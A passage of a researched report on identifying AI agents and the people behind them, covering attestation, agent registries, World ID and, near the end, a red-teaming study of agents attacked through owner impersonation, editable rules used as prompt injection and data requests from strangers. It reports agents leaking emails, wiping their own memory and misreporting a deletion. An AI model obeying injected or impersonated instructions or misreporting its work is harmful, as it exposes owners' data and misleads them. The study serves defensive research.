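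Jin and colleagues altered the filter's code 10 times, the signed statement 100 times and the answer 100 times, and the checks caught every change. Filtering and answering took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary server. Producing the signed statement added about 100 milliseconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds.

The proof covered only part of the agent. The hardware did not measure the developer's instructions, which stayed secret, and it could not have detected a change to the model, GPT-5.1, which ran on outside computers. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes a system that also measures the model's weights and any fine-tuning add-ons. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) checks the model, tools and instructions before an agent runs, but it has only run in simulation. It also does not repeat the check for agents that receive the request later, so a verified agent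 could pass the request to an altered one.

Even complete attestation would not show that the software behaves well. In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, one filter caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, so a user could receive proof that the filter had checked an answer even when it had wrongly let that answer through. Because the filter's code is public, a malicious developer could also keep testing it until something harmful got through. A prompt injection in a hotel review can redirect an agent without changing its code or its model's weights, so the fingerprints would still match.

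Some researchers try to check behaviour as well. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) compares an agent's observed actions with limits derived from the job it is authorized to do. This could catch an agent that opens a forbidden file, but not one that makes a poor choice within its limits. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, suggest watching for signs such as slower replies, which might mean someone has swapped the model. They acknowledge that an overloaded computer could cause the same delay.

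### Central and decentralised registers

Somebody has to keep the records or decide which ones to believe. In a central register, one organisation issues the IDs. With a *decentralised identifier* (DID), the agent's controller creates the ID from a key pair, and the ID points to a document containing the public key. ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents and publishing reviews of them on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single company runs.

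| | Central register | Decentralised identifier | ERC-8004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who creates the ID | The organisation in charge | The agent's controller | Anyone who pays the transaction fee |
| What links it to a real owner | The organisation's checks, if it makes any | A credential from an issuer that the relying party trusts | Nothing in the registration itself |
| What stops one owner from having many | The organisation's rules | Nothing | Only the fees |

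Ramil and colleagues argue that a central registrar is a poor fit when people can copy and retire agents within moments, on platforms that do not trust one another. A DID works without a registrar, but the hotel still needs credentials to learn about the agent's owner or performance.

In *AgentDID*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the speed and cost of such a system. They registered 100 DIDs on an Ethereum test network and found that registration took about 15 seconds. Each registration would have cost about $0.88 at the real network's average prices over the previous year. They also ran up to 50 pairs of agents at once, with one agent in each pair checking the other's credentials, its ability to do a short task, and whether both had the same record of their conversation. The full check took about 13.5 seconds, which is acceptable before a hotel booking but slow for a price query.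 The test did not cover thousands of agents checking one another at once.

ERC-8004 has been used much more widely. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and review on three blockchains from the standard's launch in late January and early February 2026 to 13 May. They also downloaded the files in which agents describe themselves.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
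|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no reviews once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

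Only about 7% of the 173,473 registered agents had a valid file listing a service, and a listed service may not work. As on Moltbook, the number of registrations is a poor measure of the number of active agents.

To find fake reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced which account first sent money to each reviewer's account and flagged reviewers who shared a source. This evidence is circumstantial, since two strangers might receive their first funds from the same exchange. But the largest groups of flagged reviewers also moved from agent to agent giving similar scores with the same labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion.

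On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of reviews included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task to support them. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the type of payment used by the agents' usual payment system.

The scores are also easy to change. An agent with two ratings of 85 needs only one rating of 100 to reach an average of 90. Xiong and colleagues found that, among agents rated on a 100-point scale, one perfect rating was enough to bring the median agent's average to 90. The standard does not restrict ratings to this scale. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

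The standard warns against averaging unfiltered reviews and leaves the filtering to other services. Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median, capping each reviewer's influence and requiring proof of a real transaction. An owner could still meet the transaction requirement by paying their own agent from another account and getting most of the money back. *AgentValve* (2026) instead limits a group's total influence to the trust that honest agents have extended to it, so adding fake members does not increase the total.

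### Objections, and the uses that survive them

Criminals will avoid IDs if they can. Chan and colleagues reply that a bank or phone company can refuse to serve agents without IDs. This could help trace fraud committed through those services, but not attacks by agents that never need the services. IDs would still help when an honest owner's agent malfunctions, because that owner has no reason to hide.

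A criminal could also borrow or buy an ID. Chan and colleagues think that people will hesitate to lend one, because the borrower could ruin its reputation. But they compare the problem to adults buying alcohol for minors, because someone with a valid ID can buy something and hand it over. Under ERC-8004, the ID is a token that its owner can sell, and the reviews stay attached to it. A fraudster could buy a well-reviewed agent and replace its software. A register can still record who owned the agent on the day of an incident, but that owner may only be someone paid to lend their name. After a sale, reputation is useful only if relying parties discount earlier reviews, and a test result is useful only if the software has not changed.

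State registers raise the opposite worry, that an ID will reveal too much. Stan (2026) reported in June that Estonia wanted to let people use an agent without giving it their entire digital identity (*Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers*). According to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), the draft law would link each agent's code to a person in a shared register, so authorities could check whom the agent acts for. At first, only individuals could register agents, and only one each. Experts warned that the plan could create security risks and fail to meet its goals. A single code per person could also make it easier to link someone's errands across services.

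Other governments are interested too. In June, China published its first national standard for connecting agents, which gives them "digital ID cards" (Cao, 2026, *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard*). In the United States, Senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. A separate bill, described in IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026), would set standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents on government and company networks. The intelligence official Doug Cossa says in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) that the US government has no unified system for its own agents.

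A government that controls a list of approved agents could exclude agents belonging to its critics or to foreign companies. Chan and colleagues warn that even without such a list, the government could force operators to reveal who uses a particular agent. They also fear that services will rank users by their agents' records and wrongly refuse some of them.

Leaving users' names out of IDs removes part of this danger. A forum can report a malfunctioning agent, and a hotel can check an agent's safety test results, without knowing who the user is. Fraud investigations require a name, but the operator could hold the name and release it only under a court order. This arrangement protects users only where courts restrain the government. As with signed requests, the case for requiring IDs is weakest on public websites.

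Cost is also a problem for small developers and people who run their own agents. Chan and colleagues suggest a free automated service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. The $0.88 estimate from Xu and colleagues suggests that an identifier alone can be cheap, but evidence about the agent costs more. The server that Jin and colleagues used for attestation cost 19.2 cents an hour, compared with about 1 cent for an ordinary server that could run the same kind of agent. Over a month of continuous use, that comes to roughly $140 instead of $8.

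Hsu and colleagues propose three levels of evidence: the institution's own description of its agent, tests it runs itself, and tests run by an independent assessor. A service could accept the first level for small purchases and require the third for large transfers. Small developers could then take part in everyday trade, but those who could not afford an assessor would be excluded from the most valuable work even if their agents were safe. Paying for an assessment would not in itself make an agent safer.

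## Personhood credentials and World ID: proving that a human stands behind an account

Investigators can use an agent's ID to find its operator, but a forum can't use it to check whether a hundred accounts belong to a hundred people. A *personhood credential* lets a user prove to a website, without giving a name, that they are a real person who has not already signed up there. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) makes the general case for them. The largest attempt to issue them is World ID, from a project co-founded by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Some of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, but the paper states that it does not endorse World ID.

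Adler and colleagues were mainly concerned about one party posing as many people. In 2017 bots sent nearly 18 million comments to a US regulator about its plan to repeal net neutrality rules. Tools that detect AI-written text would miss bots that only repost and like what real people have written. AI can also solve the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out, and can fake a selfie with a driving licence. Adler and colleagues therefore wanted the credential to depend on two things they believed AI could not do: pass as a person offline and break strong cryptography.

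### Enrolling once

Each issuer gives a person at most one credential, and neither the issuer nor the websites can trace how the person uses it. The issuer therefore must record who has enrolled without knowing which credential each person holds.

1. Ana's phone creates a secret number and calculates a public key from it. The secret stays on her phone.
2. The issuer checks her passport and looks for its number in a record of passports that people have already used.
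3. If the number is new, the issuer adds it to the record and lets Ana add her public key to a separate list of valid keys. It does not note which key is hers.

The issuer must also avoid saving the time of each entry, or it could match the passport to the key.

The limit applies to each issuer separately, so a forum that accepts three issuers may have three accounts from one person. Adler and colleagues accept this because three accounts do far less damage than a hundred, and because a single issuer for everybody would have great power over who could take part online.

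### One secret, two pseudonyms

When Ana joins a forum, her phone combines her secret with a number that belongs to that forum. The result, called a *nullifier*, is her pseudonym there. The calculation always gives the same pseudonym for that forum and an unrelated one for any other forum.

In a version with tiny numbers, Ana's secret is 6. Her phone raises a fixed number to the power of 6, divides the result by 23 and keeps the remainder. The fixed number is 2 for the issuer's list, 3 for forum A and 13 for forum B. Another user, Ben, has the secret 5.

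| | Public key on the issuer's list | Pseudonym at forum A | Pseudonym at forum B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2⁶ = 64, remainder 18 | 3⁶ = 729, remainder 16 | 13⁶ = 4,826,809, remainder 6 |
| Ben | 2⁵ = 32, remainder 9 | 3⁵ = 243, remainder 13 | 13⁵ = 371,293, remainder 4 |

If Ana tries to open a second account at forum A, her phone produces 16 again and the forum refuses. At forum B, her pseudonym is 6. With numbers this small, anyone could find her secret by trying every possibility. Real systems use numbers too large for this, so the two forums cannot match her pseudonyms even if they compare records with the issuer.

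Ana could still cheat by making up a pseudonym, so she must prove to Forum A that 16 comes from the secret behind a key on the issuer's list, without revealing the secret. She can do this with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The simplest kind would show that key 18 and pseudonym 16 come from the same secret.

1. Ana picks a random number, say 3. She sends the remainders of 2³ and 3³, which are 8 and 4.
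2. Forum A replies with a random challenge, say 4.
3. Ana multiplies the challenge by her secret and adds her random number, which gives 4 × 6 + 3 = 27. Powers in this example repeat every 11 steps, so she divides by 11 and sends the remainder, 5.
4. The forum checks her answer against the key. Both 2⁵ and 8 × 18⁴ leave a remainder of 9.
5. It checks the same answer against the pseudonym. Both 3⁵ and 4 × 16⁴ leave a remainder of 13.

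The same answer passes both checks because both numbers were computed from the same secret. A cheater could prepare for one challenge in advance, but would have only a 1 in 11 chance of receiving it, and in a real system the chance is negligible. The answer does not reveal Ana's secret, because her random number makes every answer from 0 to 10 equally likely.

This simple proof would reveal which key is Ana's, so a full system proves that the pseudonym shares its secret with a key on the list without revealing which one. Adler and colleagues mention one tool for this, ring signatures, which let someone sign as an unnamed member of a group.

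The credential doesn't hide Ana's browser or email address, so the forums could still recognise her by those. If she loses her phone and the issuer kept no link between her and her key, the issuer doesn't know which key to cancel. If it lets her register a new secret, she gets a new pseudonym at forum A and escapes any ban on the old one. Issuers can make credentials expire quickly so that a lost one soon stops working, but they still need a way to keep bans in force after renewal.

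### What World collects

World began as Worldcoin, which gave people a cryptocurrency for enrolling. Its early goals included letting everyone receive payments in Worldcoin, but Biometric Update reports that its new programme drops these goals and presents World as infrastructure for an internet full of AI.

To enrol, a person looks into the Orb, a ball-shaped camera. The Orb photographs the person's face and eyes and generates an *iris code* from the images, according to the *Biometric Data Retention Policy* (2025) of Tools for Humanity, the company that developed the system. Annett, Keagle and Giordano give the code's length as 12,800 digits. Tools for Humanity says that the Orb then deletes its data and that the person's phone keeps an encrypted copy.

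World cannot check for repeat enrolments as simply as the passport issuer can, because two photographs of the same eye differ slightly. It has to measure how similar each new code is to all the earlier ones. It does this with *multi-party computation*, in which several organisations calculate a result together from fragments that mean nothing on their own. To hide the number 7, for example, someone could give three organisations 52, 31 and 24. These add up to 107, and the organisations ignore the hundreds, which leaves 7.

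Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* quotes World as saying that three organisations do the comparison, that neither World nor Tools for Humanity is among them, and that contracts and technical barriers stop them from seeing the underlying data. World deleted its older iris codes when it moved to multi-party computation, according to The Block's *Worldcoin seeks to set 'new standard' in data protection*.

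Tools for Humanity told Fortune (2025) that it stores no biometric data. Other organisations still hold fragments of users' iris codes, which are needed to detect anyone enrolling twice. Users have to trust these organisations not to pool the fragments and rebuild the codes.

Using a World ID works much like the forum example. According to a copy of Worldcoin's white paper, a developer supplies one identifier for the app and another for the action, and the phone computes the pseudonym from both. A site that runs weekly polls could therefore allow each person one vote per poll without being able to link anyone's votes from week to week.

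### Enrolment and regulators

World had enrolled 10 million people by January 2025, according to Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million 'verified humans' amid continued legal blocks*. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported the company's April 2026 figure of 17.9 million, including roughly 1.1 million in North America. In a July statement, Eightco (2026), an investor in World, said that more than 39 million people had joined, but the Orb had verified only about 18 million of them. Those 18 million are roughly one person in 450 worldwide, too few for most websites to require a World ID from every user.

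According to the same statement, there were more than 475 million proofs in the three years after the launch. That would be about 26 per Orb-verified person if they made them all. Neither figure shows how many people still use their World ID.

World's legal position varies by country and can change quickly. The Conversation reported that Kenya had suspended the project by 2023. Adler and colleagues wrote in 2024 that some governments had restricted World because they considered its data collection illegal, and that some had since lifted their restrictions. By June 2025, according to Fortune, Spain and Hong Kong had banned it, and Germany and Argentina had opened investigations. In January 2026 Biometric Update reported that World had begun scanning in Rome while another country had undone its scans.

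World now also sells to businesses. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes tools for banks. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) reports that Zoom's business customers can use World ID to show that a caller is not a deepfake, and that World offers to put Orbs in their offices. Some of the first firms to take part, including Pantera Capital and the cryptocurrency arm of Bain Capital, had bought World's tokens, so they are not independent customers.

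### Passports and acquaintances

An issuer can check for repeat enrolments without scanning anyone's eyes. Adler and colleagues compare biometrics with government documents and with vouching by people who have already enrolled.

| | Iris scan | Government document | Vouching |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should stop a second enrolment | The new iris code resembles an old one | The document's number is already in the record | Acquaintances know that the person has enrolled |
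| Who may be unable to enrol | People with some eye disorders, or with no Orb nearby | People without documents | People with few connections |
| How someone might enrol twice | By tampering with an Orb | By using documents from two countries | By asking two separate groups of friends |

Documents have the advantage that many governments already check who receives them. Some passports and identity cards also contain a chip with signed data, so an issuer can verify them online. But *OpenAC* (Eagen, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) points out that many existing anonymous credential systems require governments to change how they issue documents, and it proposes a system meant to avoid this.

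A record of used passport numbers can also leak. Scrambling the numbers helps little if the method is public, because an attacker can scramble every possible number and look for matches. In a design described by IPTF, a group with a site on Ethereum's domain, a network of computers uses secret keys to turn each document into a tag. The same document always gives the same tag, but outsiders cannot make the tags.

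IPTF also questions whether everyone should have exactly one identity. It cites a proposal by Vitalik, one of Ethereum's founders, that the total cost of a person's identities should rise with the square of their number. If one cost 1 euro, three would cost 9 euros and a thousand would cost a million. A person could afford separate identities for work and a support group, but a thousand would be too expensive for a spammer. As with Friedman and Resnick's entry fees, the price would burden the poor most.

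Vouching does not require a government or a scanner. Adler and colleagues write that it is good at showing that somebody exists but weaker at showing that they have not enrolled before. For example, somebody known to colleagues in one city and relatives in another might collect a credential from each group. One remedy is the *pseudonym party*, which *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) examines. Everyone who wants a credential attends an event at the same time, and each person gets only one because nobody can be in two places at once.

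Biometric Update reports that the First Person Project combines vouching with credentials from other issuers and avoids a global biometric database. LF Decentralized Trust's *Proof of Personhood in Action* describes a demonstration in which a company, university or community confirms that someone is a unique member, and people who know each other exchange signed statements about their relationship. A university can easily avoid counting one student twice, but it cannot tell whether the student has also enrolled through an employer.

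### What a proof can guarantee

*A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) defines this combination mathematically. It describes each goal as an *ideal functionality*, an imaginary service that does the job perfectly. A service for forums, for example, would admit each credential holder once and tell the forum nothing else. Cryptographers then aim to prove that an attacker can gain nothing useful from the real system that they could not also gain from the imaginary one.

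Their goals include resistance to Sybil attacks and *unlinkability*, which means that nobody can connect a person's activities in different places. They also want people to be able to show that others vouch for them, or that they are over a certain age. They combine the two kinds of credential with zero-knowledge proofs to build efficient systems.

In this framework, the guarantee starts only after enrolment, because trusted authorities attest that each person is unique and no calculation can show that an official was honest or a camera worked. A corrupt issuer could put a thousand invented people on its list. Their proofs would pass every check, and a forum could not pick out the false ones because the proofs hide which key is in use. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) note in *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* that World, in its own white paper, expects determined attackers to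 fool or compromise some Orbs.

### Enrolled people who hand over their accounts

Even if the issuer is honest, the credential shows only that a person enrolled and that someone now has access to the secret. The person who enrolled may have sold the secret, rented it out or given it up under threat.

Ohlhaver and colleagues, one of whom founded Idena, found that accounts there were rented on a large scale. Idena, a blockchain launched in August 2019, paid verified people for taking part. Every one to three weeks, all participants had the same two minutes to solve six picture puzzles, which bots could not solve at the time, so very few people could pass the test for more than one account.

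Idena also discouraged people from buying accounts. It locked a fifth of each account's earnings, and withdrawing this money cancelled the account's verified status. A seller could therefore withdraw the locked money immediately after a sale and leave the buyer with a worthless account.

Instead, operators paid people to keep solving the puzzles in return for control of their accounts. A participant could earn the equivalent of $2 to $14 for about half an hour's work in each round, and some let an operator run their account in exchange for a share of that money. By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of the accounts and about 48% of the rewards. Three of them controlled about 19% of the accounts. Nearly every account had a real person behind it, but many of these people did not decide what their accounts did.

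Idena made rental especially tempting because it paid people just for having accounts. A forum that pays nothing would attract fewer operators, but a spammer might still rent accounts if each one brought in more than it cost. *The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* therefore suggests measuring these systems by the price of each additional credential. A forum could compare this price with what an attacker could gain.

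World's white paper describes two ways to check that the original person still has the credential. The phone can compare a new selfie with the face the Orb photographed, or the person can return to an Orb for another iris scan. These checks make buying a credential less useful, because the buyer's face won't match. They are weaker against rental, since the owner can take a selfie whenever the renter asks. A person controlled by an abusive partner could also pass both checks.

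Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if a service lets people use one credential without limits. Workers would verify accounts and hand them to bots, much as workers now solve website puzzles for a fraction of a cent each. A limit of one account per credential makes this more expensive, because each worker can verify only one account. The limit does not stop a person from giving that account to an AI to run romance scams, but the scammer would have one profile instead of hundreds.

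### Sending an agent

A person may also have a good reason to let software act for them. World introduced AgentKit for this purpose in March 2026. It lets a verified person link their World ID to AI agents, which can then prove that a real and unique person is behind them without revealing who it is, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*.

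A service can then set limits for each person, however many agents that person runs. In one test, World offered 500 hats to people's shopping agents, with a limit of one per verified human. The agents found the shop, applied a discount and placed the orders. Unchained reports that buyers in the United States, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom claimed all 500, and that creating more agents did not entitle anyone to more hats. The test shows that World can enforce a limit per verified human, but few people would bother to rent a stranger's World ID for a hat. Concert tickets would be a harder test because people would have more reason to rent one.

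Payment alone would not have enforced the limit. A World engineer interviewed in DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human* argues that agents that can pay for themselves could easily buy up anything scarce. On a network such as Moltbook, where registered agents far outnumbered owners, a per-person limit would stop owners from gaining votes by adding agents.

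The proof does not show that the person approved a particular purchase. According to Unchained, users connect their World ID to an online tool, generate an API key and link it to the agent. If a thief copied the key, or a prompt injection redirected the agent, a real person would still be behind the account. Axios reports that World is working with the software companies Okta and Vercel on tools to verify that a human approved certain actions. Such approval is better evidence than enrolment, provided the person sees what they are approving.

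Adler and colleagues also see personhood credentials as a way to enforce suspensions. If an agent cheats other users, a marketplace can suspend its owner's pseudonym, and the owner cannot return with another agent under the same credential. But the victims need the owner's name to sue, and the credential is designed not to reveal it.

A dating site might have the opposite aim and forbid agents from holding conversations. The credential is little help there, because a verified member can switch on an agent after logging in. The site would have to look for signs of automation, such as an account that is active at all hours.

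### Exclusion, eye scans and anonymous speech

About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to a figure cited by Adler and colleagues, and refugees may find it especially hard to get or keep one. If websites accepted only credentials based on documents, they would exclude these people. Iris scans could include many of them, since almost everyone has an iris, but Forrester notes that eye disorders may make recognition less accurate.

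Adler and colleagues reply that the alternatives exclude people too. Subscriptions and card checks are hardest on the poor, and without a better method websites may demand full identification. They suggest that websites accept several kinds of credential and use them for extra features, leaving the basic service open to everyone. But an optional check could gradually become compulsory. For example, an employee whose company has put an Orb in the office may not feel free to refuse to use it.

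Iris scans carry a risk that passwords and passports do not, because people cannot replace their eyes if the data is stolen. World's supporters can answer that the Orb deletes its images, that no single organisation holds a complete iris code, and that a stolen code does not unlock anyone's cryptocurrency. Ohlhaver and colleagues agree that the cryptocurrency is safe, since a separate private key protects it. But they describe how a thief who had someone's iris data and could fool an Orb might replace that person's World ID and take over their identity.

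Outsiders also find it hard to confirm that an Orb does what World says. World has published the device's designs, which Adler and colleagues consider helpful but insufficient, because a particular Orb could still contain hidden changes. World pays people to enroll, and The Conversation reports that critics see this as in effect bribing them to give up sensitive data. A person who needs the money may be less likely to ask what happens to the scan.

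The dispute over anonymous speech is about trust as much as cryptography. Someone who criticises the government on an anonymous forum may fear that the state can link her posts to the passport it checked. She might stay silent even if the cryptography makes that impossible. If she refuses the credential, readers may take her for a bot. Adler and colleagues recognise both dangers. They also note that if most honest owners verified their AI agents, unverified agents would come under suspicion, so even a voluntary system can pressure people to enrol.

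The main defence of personhood credentials is that they reveal much less than the identity checks they could replace. A forum that now asks for a photograph of a passport could instead learn only that the user is a person who doesn't already have an account there. This argument is strong for websites that already demand identification, but much weaker for forums that don't, because the credential would be a new requirement for posting.

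A hostile government could also deny credentials to its critics or keep Orbs out of the country. Multiple issuers help only if the critics can reach one that the government does not control and the forum accepts its credentials.

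## Agents of Chaos: whose instructions does an agent obey?

AI agents, like websites, are relying parties. An agent takes instructions from its owner, but it also receives emails from strangers, messages in group chats and the text of web pages, and it has to work out which of these to obey. In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues examined how agents cope when people try to mislead them. They gave six agents email, chat, file storage and control of a computer. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks interacting with the agents and looking for weaknesses.

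The agents ran on OpenClaw, the program agents usually use to reach Moltbook. Each had its own virtual machine, and they communicated mostly by email or on the chat service Discord. The agents could run any command on their machines and rewrite the files containing their own instructions. Four of them (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) used Kimi K2.5, a model that anyone can download. The other two (Doug and Mira) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

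Each agent had an *owner*, who set it up and controlled its permissions. The agents rarely acted unless someone prompted them, perhaps partly because OpenClaw's scheduled tasks often failed to run.

### Requests from people who were not the owner

The agents did most of what people other than their owners asked, unless a request looked plainly harmful. Doug and Mira listed files, moved data and ran commands for a researcher who was not their owner, although this did not benefit their owner and used computing time that he would normally pay for. Doug refused another researcher's request to arrange a meeting with the owner, but revealed the owner's private email address in the process.

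Ash gave away much more. A researcher accused it of breaching his privacy, said time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash sent him 124 records with senders' addresses and subject lines, mostly for messages that had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the contents, Ash sent the text of nine unrelated emails.

The wording of a request could matter more than who made it. The researchers planted an invented owner's bank details, medical information and Social Security number in emails that Jarvis managed. Jarvis refused when a non-owner asked directly for the Social Security number, but when he asked for the whole email, Jarvis sent it with the number included.

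Even asking for confirmation did not help when an agent asked the wrong person. A non-owner told Ash a secret by email and then wanted the email deleted. Ash had no tool for deleting a single message, so it proposed resetting its email account. It checked twice that the non-owner agreed, without consulting its owner, and then wiped its email software, which the owner had to reinstall. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still in the mailbox on the email provider's website.

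Ash's owner did influence it when he intervened. After Ash published six researchers' names without their consent, one of them kept rejecting its apologies and demanding larger concessions until Ash agreed to leave the chat server. The owner then told Ash that the server belonged to Ash and that it should kick out anyone who wanted it to leave, and Ash stayed.

### The impostor and the editable rulebook

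Ash's owner was called Chris. A researcher asked Ash for information about other users, and Ash refused. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash detected that the account's user ID, which stays the same when the display name changes, was not its owner's, and refused again.

The researcher then opened a private channel under the false name. Ash could not see the earlier conversation there, and it accepted the impostor because of the name and the tone of the messages. It began a system shutdown, deleted the files that held its memory and character, and let the impostor rename it and reassign administrative access. Several researchers had tried to impersonate an owner before one found this method. After the two weeks, another researcher used the same method to make Ash email its whole mailing list a false accusation about a named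 man.

Another attacker gained control without impersonating anyone. He persuaded Ash to write rules for the chat server with him and to save a link to them in its memory. He could still edit the rules, so he later added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in particular ways. When he reminded Ash to check the rules, it tried to persuade other agents to shut down. It also removed people from the server when he added them to a list of banned members. Ash sent the link to Jarvis unprompted, which could have given the attacker influence over a second agent.

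### Attacks that failed

Shapira and colleagues also report attempts that the agents resisted. A researcher tried to use an agent to spread harmful instructions to other agents, first hiding them in encoded text and then putting them in a picture. The agent read both and refused. It also rejected more than 14 versions of a message containing fake administrator commands. In another test, an agent refused to forge the sender's address on an email, even when the researcher called it a harmless exercise. Jarvis, which had revealed confidential emails, refused to alter them, although it shared storage with the email server and could have reached the files.

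A researcher emailed the agents Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner, Andy, and said that an impostor had taken over Andy's accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the story, but their check was weak. They verified it by messaging Andy's Discord account, which an impostor would have controlled if the story had been true. Each agent also took the other's agreement as further evidence, although both had relied on the same check.

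### What a study without rates can show

Shapira and colleagues wanted only to prove that such failures are possible, which takes one example of each. They did not try to estimate how often agents fail, and they did not record every unsuccessful attack, so their cases cannot be used to calculate what share of impostors or strangers would succeed.

The study can't show which model is safer either. The most damaging failures involved Ash and Jarvis, which used Kimi, but the researchers did not run the same tests on both models. Results also differed between agents with the same model and owner. When a researcher asked Doug and Mira to move a file, Doug refused and Mira did it.

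The conditions were also unusually permissive, since the agents had no restrictions on their tools and OpenClaw was still an early product. An agent that could only read a calendar would have had far less information to disclose.

Estimating a rate requires repeating a fixed test and counting every result. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) did this for failures that occur without an attacker, by giving agents ordinary tasks and simulating errors such as a missing file or web page. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs (65%), the agent responded with unsafe behaviour of medium or high severity, such as searching unrelated files or contacting outsiders. In about half of those cases it did not tell the user.

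In the main set of runs, which used GPT-5, 120 of the 228 errors given to each agent program were missing web pages. A different mix of errors could have produced a different overall rate, so the 65% does not predict how often an office assistant would misbehave.

### Why an agent can mistake text for an order

A well-written booking program keeps commands and data apart. If a guest types "cancel all bookings" in the name field, the program stores those words as her name. A language model receives both commands and data in one sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts what should come next.

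Before each step, an agent's software builds the model's input from the owner's standing instructions, the agent's saved memory, the conversation so far and any email or web page the agent has just opened. Markers show where each part starts and what kind of source it came from. Training can teach the model to treat the parts differently, but the model processes them all in the same calculation, so a sentence on a web page can affect the next action much as a sentence from the owner does.

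Prompt injection exploits this. It is *direct* if the attacker writes to the agent, and *indirect* if the attacker plants text in something the agent will read later, such as a document. The editable rulebook was an indirect injection that had entered Ash's memory. An instruction file in an add-on can work the same way.

Ash's instructions named its owner, but the model could not verify that a message came from him and had to infer authority from the text. Shapira and colleagues observe that the agents tended to satisfy whoever had spoken most recently, urgently or forcefully. They conclude that prompt injection is a structural feature of these systems, and that nobody can reliably authenticate instructions while the model receives them mixed with data.

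The structural point is sound, but it applies only to the model. The software around the model can identify which account sent a message and which website a page came from. It can pass that information on in a form that an attacker cannot change, or use it to block an action regardless of the model's output.

### Checking accounts instead of names

Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent Discord ID in the agent's instructions, so that the agent can recognise him in any channel. This would probably have stopped the impostor, since Ash had already caught the false name once by checking the ID. The protection would be stronger if ordinary software compared the IDs before the message reached the model, because a persuasive message could not change the result.

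An ID would not have protected the 124 email records, because the researcher who obtained them did not claim to be the owner and Ash sent them anyway. The agent also needed a rule about what other people may ask for. An owner might let colleagues propose a meeting or ask about a project, let everyone else leave a message, and reserve files and commands for himself. Software could enforce this by withholding the file and command tools whenever someone else makes a request.

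IDs are also harder to use outside a single service. An email sender can forge the address that the recipient sees, and the same person has different IDs on Discord, email and the telephone. An ID will also still match if a thief takes over the real account. Doug and Mira would have needed to reach Andy some other way to rule that out. A signed permission, like the one the Harbour Hotel checked, is better evidence than an account name, but only if the thief does not also have the key used to sign it.

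### Teaching a model to rank its sources

Developers also train models to prioritize some sources over others. OpenAI calls this an *instruction hierarchy*. Its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, sets out a "chain of command" with six levels.

1. Root rules, which nobody can override.
2. System rules, which only OpenAI can set.
3. Instructions from the developer who built the application.
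4. Instructions from the user.
5. Guidelines, which are defaults that the context can override.
6. Material with no authority, including tool output, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages.

A web page or email that the agent fetches with a tool belongs to the last level. The model may use the facts in it but should ignore its instructions, unless someone with authority has told the model to follow them. If the user writes "do the jobs listed in Sam's email", the model should follow the list because the user has delegated authority to it.

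Anthropic has a similar scheme. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith use the word "principals" for Anthropic, the operators who build products with its models, and the users. They want Claude to give each party an appropriate amount of trust. They generally prefer developing a model's judgment to giving it strict rules, because rules fail in situations nobody foresaw. But they acknowledge that clear rules make it harder to manipulate a model into behaving badly.

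These rankings apply to types of message, which may not correspond to people. OpenAI uses the user role for what end users write and for other data the model should see. If a chat program delivers both the owner's and a stranger's messages in that role, they have the same rank, and under OpenAI's rules the later of two conflicting instructions replaces the earlier one. A model that follows the chain of command perfectly could therefore let the stranger overrule the owner.

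Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking mathematically. Start with *B*₀, the set of all possible responses. Go through the sources from the highest rank to the lowest, and let *Cᵢ* be the responses that satisfy source *i*. Then

*Bᵢ* = *Bᵢ*₋₁ ∩ *Cᵢ* if at least one response is in both sets, and *Bᵢ* = *Bᵢ*₋₁ otherwise.

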